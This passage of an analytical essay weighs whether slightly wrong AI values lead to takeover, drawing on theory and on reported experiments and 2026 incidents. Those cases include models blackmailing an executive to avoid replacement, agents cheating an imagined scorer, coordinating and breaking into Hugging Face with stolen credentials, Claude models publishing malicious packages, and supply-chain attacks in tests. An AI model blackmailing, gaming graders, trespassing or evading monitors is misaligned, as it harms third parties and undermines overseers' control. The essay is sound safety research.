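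Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete goal eventually leads to results like this under two conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the states that are both achievable and at least as good as a given level of utility must form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low.

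These conditions don't always hold. If someone with two bank accounts cares only about the combined balance, a robot that fills one account by emptying the other does no harm. In the example with three goods, knowledge can't fall below zero, so on the square-root view omitting it reduces value by only 18%.

The theorem also applies only to goals that give no weight to something the person values. An AI that valued both savings and rest, but weighted them slightly wrong, would stop well before the person collapsed from exhaustion.

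#### Remedies in the model

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that its goal omits. Any improvement by the robot's standards is then also an improvement for the person. This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone many attributes that nobody has written down.

Alternatively, the person can check on the robot at regular intervals and either give it a new goal or switch it off. Suppose the robot takes from omitted attributes only when doing so frees resources for its goal, and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. The person can then ask for whatever they most need at the time and be sure of some improvement. A wasteful robot removes this guarantee, because it might ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before the next check. In the illustration, the person would ask for savings and stop the robot once savings and rest were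 in balance.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the best result by combining the two methods. At each check, the person picks the attribute they would most like to increase and the one they would least mind reducing. The robot increases the first at the expense of the second and leaves everything else alone. If returns diminish in the usual way, repeating this leads to the best achievable state.

The person has to notice what is running short, which is hard for something like community well-being. The robot also has to let them change its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention this requirement but don't prove that a robot would meet it, and instrumental convergence is a reason to worry that it wouldn't. Their theorem shows how an uncorrected error could become very harmful, but it doesn't explain why an AI would prevent people from correcting it.

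Stopping early would also help, since the robot's work at first made the person in the illustration better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss reducing the harm from a flawed goal by limiting how hard an AI optimises.

### Why good proxies fail at the extremes

Someone choosing among ordinary homes could do fairly well by picking the one with the most windows, because larger and brighter homes tend to have more of them. But the number of windows is a poor guide when the search includes every building in the city, because the building with the most is probably an office block.

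This is an example of extremal Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target. Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. A proxy may track what people want among the options they usually consider, but a powerful AI searches a far larger set, where the correlation may not hold. At worst, the option that scores highest on the proxy is no better than a random one, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless to people.

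Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because it doesn't explain when and why the correlation would break down. The correlation can't break down much if the proxy is nearly right about everything. Suppose an AI rates every possible outcome from 0 to 100 and is never off by more than 3 points. However hard it searches, the outcome it chooses can be at most 6 points worse than the best one, since it can overrate its choice by at most 3 points and underrate the best outcome by at most 3.

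The argument for fragility therefore depends on what "slightly wrong" means. An AI that slightly misjudges the value of every outcome loses only a little of what humans value, but one that judges familiar outcomes correctly and strange ones very badly could lose nearly all of it. Tests on familiar outcomes might not reveal which of these AIs the developers have built.

### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, doubts that an AI trained on human examples would make the kind of error that Yudkowsky describes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that each of his examples removes one human value completely. She thinks the examples show only that human values don't survive the total loss of one component, and that they are little evidence about smaller errors.

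She compares it to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look right. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever do. Nearly all the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits look normal to her, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. In her view, forgetting boredom is the mistake of a person trying to write down human values from memory, and that approach may have seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now.

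Grace adds that she can't describe a slight error in values that would be catastrophic. She doesn't see, for example, why it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different idea of justice, or valued satisfaction a little too much compared with joy.

The last row of the table suggests one answer. For small changes from 3, 3, 3, the sum of the three amounts is a good guide to their product. An AI that had seen only small changes could learn to add where it should have multiplied, and it would make few mistakes until it had the power to make large changes. This shows that an error can be very small in ordinary life and enormous once an AI can make large changes, though it doesn't show that real AIs learn human values this way.

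Training could also leave out something important, such as the value of consciousness. Every happy person in an AI's training examples is conscious, so the AI can't learn from them whether consciousness matters or only the behaviour that goes with it. A photograph shows whether a face has a nose, but the AI would have no comparable evidence that it had missed something present in every example.

The comparison with faces is also limited because the program Grace describes produces typical faces and doesn't search for the highest-scoring one. When researchers have searched for images that a recognition program scores very highly, they have sometimes got patterns that people can't recognise at all. An AI that imitated decent human behaviour would be more like the face generator, while one that searched for the best possible future by its own estimate would be more like the search for high-scoring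 images.

Grace accepts that an AI might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. But those values would not be just slightly wrong, so explaining the danger would no longer require fragility.

### Sensitive to what, and under what conditions

In an earlier essay from 2019, Grace asked what would happen if AI became a large part of the world without abruptly taking over. In that case, people could still change the AIs, use them differently and build new ones. She thought the result would depend on how strongly wrong values pushed the world off course compared with how quickly people could correct it.

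According to a later review of that essay, the two sides were often answering different questions. Fragility is how much worse the outcome gets when the motives of powerful agents change in a particular way. That depends on the change and on the rest of the situation, so human values can't simply be fragile or not fragile. Even with the same error in mind, someone who imagines a single AI rapidly taking over will call them fragile, while someone who imagines many AIs under reasonable laws may not.

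How much is lost also depends on how the AI chooses. Suppose two AIs use the number of windows to find a home. One searches for the building with the most windows. The other is a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better options, such as the top tenth of ordinary homes. The quantiliser will probably choose a pleasant home, even though it uses the same flawed measure.

Grace makes a similar point about systems that don't maximise anything. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as raising its hands when it reaches a certain place. It could be reliably useful without looking for strange new ways to tidy the house. She argues that if maximisers tend to cause damaging surprises, customers have a reason to prefer less single-minded systems. Customers might still buy dangerous ones if most of the harm fell on other people.

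A commenter on the 2019 essay objected that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two sets of values. "Person" and "thing that talks like a person" may seem like similar concepts to a human and very different ones to an AI, or the reverse. The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Suppose the best outcome is worth 100, and errors of size *x* and *y* in two directions reduce its value to 100 − 50*x*² − 0.5*y*². An error of 1 in the first direction reduces the value by 50, while the same error in the second reduces it by only 0.5.

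These points limit how much fragility can support the case for takeover. The alarming version of the claim assumes that one agent can push the whole world as far as it likes towards its own values and that nobody can stop it. Anyone who uses it to explain why a slightly misaligned AI would be disastrous has already assumed that the AI is in control.

### Whether curiosity would return by itself

Another objection is that some human values may be useful to almost any agent. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still have reason to study mathematics, develop better technology, learn from history and play games that resembled conflicts it might face. One critic of Yudkowsky expected such an AI's life to supply material for more interesting books than humanity has ever written. On this view, boredom is useful to any agent, because one that never tried anything new would miss information it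 could use.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) anticipates part of this objection. He expects a paperclip maximiser to explore early and then repeat the best method it has found, like the newcomer who settles on one restaurant. It would devote fewer resources to research as discoveries became smaller and harder to find.

Suppose an AI gives up one day's production to do research that makes every later day 0.1% more productive. The research is worthwhile if more than 1,000 days remain. If the next discovery would improve production by only 0.0001%, more than a million days must remain. An AI with billions of years ahead of it would therefore do research for a long time, but that time could still be a tiny part of its history.

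Human boredom is also more selective than a general interest in useful information. Yudkowsky notes that people don't get bored with thinking, or with obeying the same laws of physics every day, but would hate to play one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if a few pixels changed colour each time. An alien species with a different idea of what counts as repetition might fill its civilisation with experiences that it found varied but people would find identical.

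Some readers thought Yudkowsky was describing his own tastes. One commenter said that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for the status. Another pointed out that some players enjoy thousands of rounds of Mario Kart. If they are right, a future with less novelty than he wants might be quite good for many people.

In a comment on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gave an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of humanlike boredom and a low chance of a sense of humour. He gave a paperclip maximiser a medium chance of something like pleasure and pain, and a low chance of the other two. Evolution might therefore produce some human values again, but he saw less reason to expect them in an AI that had gained its abilities in another way.

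He has also replied that a paperclip maximiser's history might be interesting but have nobody in it to enjoy it. This seems the more important objection. Curiosity could be useful to almost any agent, but it doesn't follow that the agent would be conscious or that its discoveries would make anybody's life better.

### A disappointing future and a deadly one

The critic who expected the interesting books also conceded that a paperclip maximiser would create far less of what humans value than a well-aligned AI would, but she thought it might still create more than humanity has in its whole history. Both claims could be true, because a future can contain more value than all of history and still have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible future.

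*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes Surviving, the probability that people avoid a future with almost no value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if they do. A summary of the paper, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compares reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and close, or if the ship has good navigation and is aiming for it.

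Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few possible futures come close to the best one. In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. A society that achieves 90% on each of 20 factors would get only 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of the best possible value. A single serious moral mistake, such as mistreating a vast population of digital minds, could also lose most of the value.

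This is the same calculation as in the product column of the table, on a much larger scale, and the result depends just as heavily on multiplying the factors. If the same 20 factors were separate goods whose values were added, achieving 90% of each would preserve 90% of the total. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post, notes that with hundreds of factors the average future might be worth only 10<sup>−20</sup> of the best. Improving the future could then matter far more than ensuring there is one, even if improving it were extremely difficult. The post also objects that the model can't represent a future worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering.

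*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future worth 10<sup>−5</sup> of the best one must be barren. Today's world without any harm or pain might be worth no more than that, yet most people would be delighted to live in it.

Losing most of the best possible future is therefore different from human extinction. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI could leave people the Earth and its sunlight, and use everything else in the solar system for projects that humans considered pointless. That would waste an enormous opportunity without killing anyone. Conversely, an AI could kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, which on some moral views might produce a great deal of value.

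Slightly wrong values could lead an AI to spare people or not, depending on the kind of error. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare would be dangerous, because even one part in two billion of the available energy would be worth taking if doing so had no downside for the AI. A weak concern for people might save them if the AI saw their deaths as a serious loss and additional energy as a small gain. But an AI that treated human lives as another use of energy, and a slightly inefficient one, might leave people nothing, as in the last row of the table.

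### Whether other people's values are any safer

If a slight difference in values is enough to ruin the future, a difference between two humans might ruin it too. Grace points out that people would probably disagree to some extent even after unlimited reflection. One person might also reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI's values might fall within it. A future under that AI would be no worse, on average, than one under a randomly chosen stranger.

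Grace allows that this might still be a huge loss for someone whose ideal future was far better, by their standards, than anyone else's. But that person should worry about other people as well as AI. Even an AI that served one person perfectly might create a future most others considered nearly worthless. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* collects passages on this problem.

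Carlsmith thinks the argument from extremal Goodhart applies here because it sets no limit on which differences in values matter. Some of his friends would accept a future in which people replayed an ideal experience forever, or lived in a machine that gave them pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky uses such futures to show what goes wrong when one human value is missing. If Carlsmith's friends kept their views after reflection, the argument would imply that they are almost as bad as paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

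Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city. A passenger going a few stops can take any of them. Past the shared track, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers mostly agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but they could want very different things for the galaxy.

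People's values might converge after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. He notes that Soares expects the first AIs to be a mess of conflicting impulses, with their eventual goals depending on how they resolve the conflicts. Human minds are also a mess of conflicting impulses, so anyone who thinks reflection could lead an AI to almost any goals has to explain why it wouldn't do the same to a person.

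Taken far enough, the argument leads to the absurd conclusion that people should distrust their own future selves as well as everyone else, because reading a book or falling in love may change their values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, because he thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If human values can differ somewhat without the future losing most of its value, he thinks this could be a clue about AI as well.

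That clue would be most relevant to an AI whose values differed from ours in the ways that people's values differ from one another's. Humans mostly share an interest in conscious experience and at least some sympathy for others, so their disagreements may be more like the wrong weights of 4, 4, 1 than like a missing good. An AI might agree with someone more closely than their neighbours do on almost every question, yet lack one value that all of them take for granted. The average difference between its answers and theirs would not reveal this.

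## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

An AI can lack a value without its answers showing it, so researchers also test how AI systems act when given a task, tools and a reason to misbehave. A result supports the argument from complex values to takeover only if the system has the wrong values and they cause it to seek power or protection as a means to something else. Most published experiments provide much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than of its cause.

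### Blackmail at an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

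Some versions of Anthropic's blackmail experiment gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, some only threatened to replace it, and some did both. The models behaved safely when Anthropic removed the conflict and the threat, so the pressure made a difference. But Anthropic had supplied the conflicting goal in a sentence or so, so it did not come from a failed attempt to describe human values to the model. If the model's values were at fault, the problem was that they did not weigh heavily enough against blackmail.

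In one version of the experiment, Anthropic told the model that its replacement would have the same goals. Instrumental convergence gives an agent little reason to resist in that case, because its work will continue without it. Models still blackmailed the executive, so either they placed some value on their own survival or they were playing a character who did.

The role-play explanation is serious, because the inbox contains little besides a threat and a secret, and language models are trained on many stories in which somebody uses a secret like that. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. These figures are evidence against the simplest form of the explanation, that models misbehave because they can tell nothing is at stake. But a model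 playing a role might also write that its situation is real, so the figures don't rule out role-play altogether.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic attributing the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. In the same passage, Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use, at its own company or any other.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from the same year, tests for instrumental goals more directly. It gives language models written tasks and checks their answers for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or making copies of themselves. For example, one model that had been asked to make money tried to copy itself. The copying was instrumental, but it served a goal the user had set. The benchmark also uses scenarios written with these behaviours in mind, so its results are better evidence of what models will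 do when a shortcut is apparent than of how often they look for one.

In 2024 researchers found that a model with largely benign values acted to stop retraining from changing them. A 2025 follow-up study of many models found the same behaviour in only a few. The behaviour is an example of an AI protecting its values as a means to an end, but badly wrong values didn't cause it.

### A narrow fault that spreads

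Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes an experiment in which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data. Before the fine-tuning, none of the model's answers to the test questions counted as misaligned. Afterwards, 40.7% did, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

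Thorstad's argument left open whether an error in training can weaken many values together. Emergent misalignment is evidence that it can, since fine-tuning a model on risky financial data also worsened its conduct on subjects unrelated to finance.

The same result also poses a difficulty for the view that developers must put human values into an AI piece by piece. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that went with honesty in the original model, and strengthened that pattern in the damaged one. The damaged model's honesty score rose to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both higher than before the damage. Its misaligned answers fell to 24.2% and 20.8%, although the researchers had adjusted it only for honesty. If good conduct on many subjects is linked inside a model, developers may be able to instil much of it at once.

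*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage to a model's alignment from narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example.

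A plausible explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a reckless character that the model had already learned to imitate. This fits the view, from the 2025 debate about alignment by default, that later training mostly selects among characters the model has learned from human writing. If that view is right, both good and bad values would be easier for a model to acquire than if its values were drawn at random. However, the damage in both studies appeared in the model's answers, and neither study showed a model seeking power to achieve a goal.

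### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident so far began as a routine test in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AIs can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Each had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw, and the instructions ruled out any other method. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete this way.

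Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found one another. About 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there within five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

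METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI for a total of six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the METR staff, Ajeya Cotra, had predicted in 2022 that training would push models towards whatever scored best.

The agents worked out the flags for their tasks within hours but didn't submit them. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so an agent could have got full marks just by submitting its flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a scorer they had largely imagined, and they broke into another company's systems mainly to learn more about this scorer.

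#### What the agents were after

METR used AI classifiers to review the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
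| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to understand the scorer in around 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or other agents' records in about 30. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

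Two thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, so this is a clear case of AIs gathering resources as a means. It was also outside any simulation. The end that the resources served was a pass mark on a test, however. None of the reasons on the list is a view about what the world should be like, and METR found that activity fell sharply after the attack turned up nothing useful about the scorer. (A large number of agents had also stopped running by then, for reasons METR couldn't establish.)

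Self-preservation hardly appeared. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably wreck their own chances, so that the others could learn from the result. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead if it would "accept permadeath", and the volunteer, which thought its own task was already lost, decided to do so. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, an agent that can't win has no reason to protect itself, and giving even a little weight to the others' success can be reason enough to sacrifice itself for them. An OpenAI researcher offered a simpler explanation for the cooperation: OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some settings. METR didn't investigate this.

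#### What the agents knew

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded otherwise. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another proposed emailing a real researcher for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea after a different agent vetoed it as social engineering.

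Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A scan of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

This weakens the hope that a few power-seeking AIs would face a majority of well-behaved ones. Most of the agents were copies of one model, with similar tasks, reading the same messages. They therefore shared the fault, and each was exposed to the others' failures. If 700 separate companies had each built one agent, it would be very surprising for nearly all of them to go wrong in the same week.

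The incident partly confirms Cotra's prediction. The agents constantly reasoned about the scorer and treated a passing score as the purpose of the work. But a model that did whatever scored best would have submitted its flag and stopped. The agents also made no effort to disguise their written reasoning, though a scorer that read the full record could have seen their plans there. METR suggests that they may have learned this behaviour in training, because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' written reasoning. The agents' behaviour looks more like habits from years' worth of graded exercises than a worked-out scheme. This fits Turner's point that rewards can shape what an AI does without becoming its goal.

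METR's scans found that agents often tried to mislead automated checks, but found only rare, weak signs that they tried to deceive people. The second finding is less certain than the account of the attack. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR can't rule out that the copies misled it. About 7% of the agents had also falsified small parts of their own records, though only as experiments, as far as METR could tell.

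### Overreach elsewhere

Anthropic has had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In four incidents, Claude models, each working alone, broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

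Anthropic no longer thinks the models simply believed they were in a simulation, although they wrote that they were and it accepted this at first. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless in pursuit of its task. Anthropic found no evidence that the model had goals beyond the task, that agents coordinated with each other or that they tried to evade oversight.

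Anthropic found examples of this kind of reasoning in its training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on, so it isn't clear that training rewarded it. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause, but adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the bias.

The *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in which agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI attributes the actions to the agents' persistent pursuit of their assigned objective. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed.

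AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, in a full simulation with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks turned off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on, even though nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. No real system was at risk, and Astra may have noticed that. But both models faced the same test, so its artificiality alone doesn't explain why Astra completed attacks more often. Greater ability might explain it, since the figures count only completed attacks, not failed attempts.

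OpenAI has also found the problem in its own tests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in September 2026, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The reported reason again concerns how far a model will go to complete a task, and doesn't suggest that the model had a plan of its own.

### Whether a narrow goal is enough

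The formula for takeover also covers cheating on a test, if *T* now stands for the value of a pass mark, *I* for how much the agent objects to cheating, and *p* for the chance that the cheating works. An agent with an impossible task gets nothing for honest work, so *B* is 0. If it cheats and fails, it also gets nothing, so *F* is 0. It then cheats whenever:

*p*(*T* − *I*) > 0

Any chance of success, however small, is enough for the agent to cheat if it wants to pass more than it objects to cheating. Suppose instead that an honest report that the task is impossible earned half marks. With *T* at 1, *B* at 0.5 and no objection to cheating, the agent would cheat only if it had a better than even chance of getting away with it. OpenAI's test happened to combine many impossible tasks with agents that objected only weakly to cheating.

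The complexity of human values plays no part in this calculation. Computers, passwords and allies can be useful to an agent even for a goal as short as "pass the test". A reader made the same point in a comment on the investigator's essay about the attack. He suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful ways to do that. The investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot. The two views are compatible, because a narrow goal can explain the attack without making it less alarming.

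Someone who thinks complexity matters could reply that it does so through *I*. People who set a task can't list everything they would object to, just as the family couldn't in its notes for the house-sitter. Anthropic's prompts didn't say which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with a similar name. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was a legitimate target, and attacked it. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An unstated limit was therefore part of the problem in that case, and stating it helped.

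The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had all the information about human values that they needed. Their instructions limited them to one method, and one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. The rule against breaking into a stranger's computers is about as simple as human values get, and the agents could state it and apply it correctly. But predicting what people want is different from preferring it, and the agents gave the rule too little weight. This is a small-scale example of what Thorstad calls underweighting.

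So AIs can gather resources and break rules because they have a narrow goal and only a weak objection to doing so, even when nobody has failed to capture complex values. This supports the argument's claim about instrumental convergence, at least for modest kinds of power, without relying on its claim about complexity. The agents' goal was so short-term that there is also reason to doubt they would attempt a takeover, but this limit will weaken if companies give their agents longer tasks.

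### Evidence of better conduct

Anthropic searched for other incidents by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. Most of the transcripts scanned presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so four in 481 million understates how often Claude misbehaves when it can. But the result suggests that the behaviour needs unusual conditions, such as instructions to carry out a cyberattack.

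Models have also stopped on their own. An internal Anthropic model had wrongly concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet, and it stopped its attack as soon as it recognised the mistake. Anthropic avoids drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model usually continued when researchers reran it from the same point.

Newer Claude models do better in a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 did the most harm. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Both newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so perhaps they would have refused in a real one. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing about the real internet, which makes the statement alone weak evidence that they would have refused.

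OpenAI likewise considers Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In one of its simulations, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in every 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. The software security company Socket reports these figures in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

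Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests but was over four times as likely to carry out an attack in AISI's. Both results can be true because an average depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI simulated a very large number of tasks, few of which can have depended on attacking anybody, while AISI put the model in a situation where an attack was a way forward. A model could become more obedient in ordinary work and also more able and willing to attack in the rare cases where obedience means failing, and those cases matter more for the argument about takeover.

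### Systems that could take over

Both kinds of result are limited evidence about AI takeover, because none of the systems tested could have taken over the world, so none had to decide whether to.

One would expect good conduct both from an AI with decent values and from Bostrom's treacherous AI while it was still weak. If both would pass a test, a pass gives no reason to favour one explanation over the other. A test can distinguish them only if the deceptive AI would sometimes fail, because it misjudges whether anyone is watching or is too impatient to wait. Current models reason about tests and graders, and the Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when OpenAI instructed them to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

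Larger tests don't solve this. Suppose a model had completed all 54,218 of OpenAI's simulated tasks without a serious fault. A common rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials, would give 95% confidence that its failure rate on such tasks was below about 1 in 18,000. A million copies each doing one task a day might still fail 55 times a day. More importantly, the calculation applies only to tasks drawn from the same pool as those tested, and no test includes a real chance to seize control of a country.

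Bad conduct is just as hard to extrapolate from. A patient AI that wanted lasting power wouldn't have revealed itself by attacking a well-known company for a test score. OpenAI deactivated the research model afterwards and cut off access even for most of its own researchers. The attack is therefore evidence that these agents weren't waiting for a better chance to take power, but it is weak evidence about their successors, which may have different goals or more patience.

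An AI that commits a crime to pass a test won't necessarily do far worse for a greater reward. These agents, like people, weren't that consistent. One of them kept using stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's systems but did not delete or reboot machines, because it considered that a serious ethical risk. It had a weak objection to trespassing and a stronger one to causing damage. An objection to disempowering humanity might be stronger still, or might give way as easily as the one to trespassing. No experiment has yet offered an AI a large enough reward to find out.
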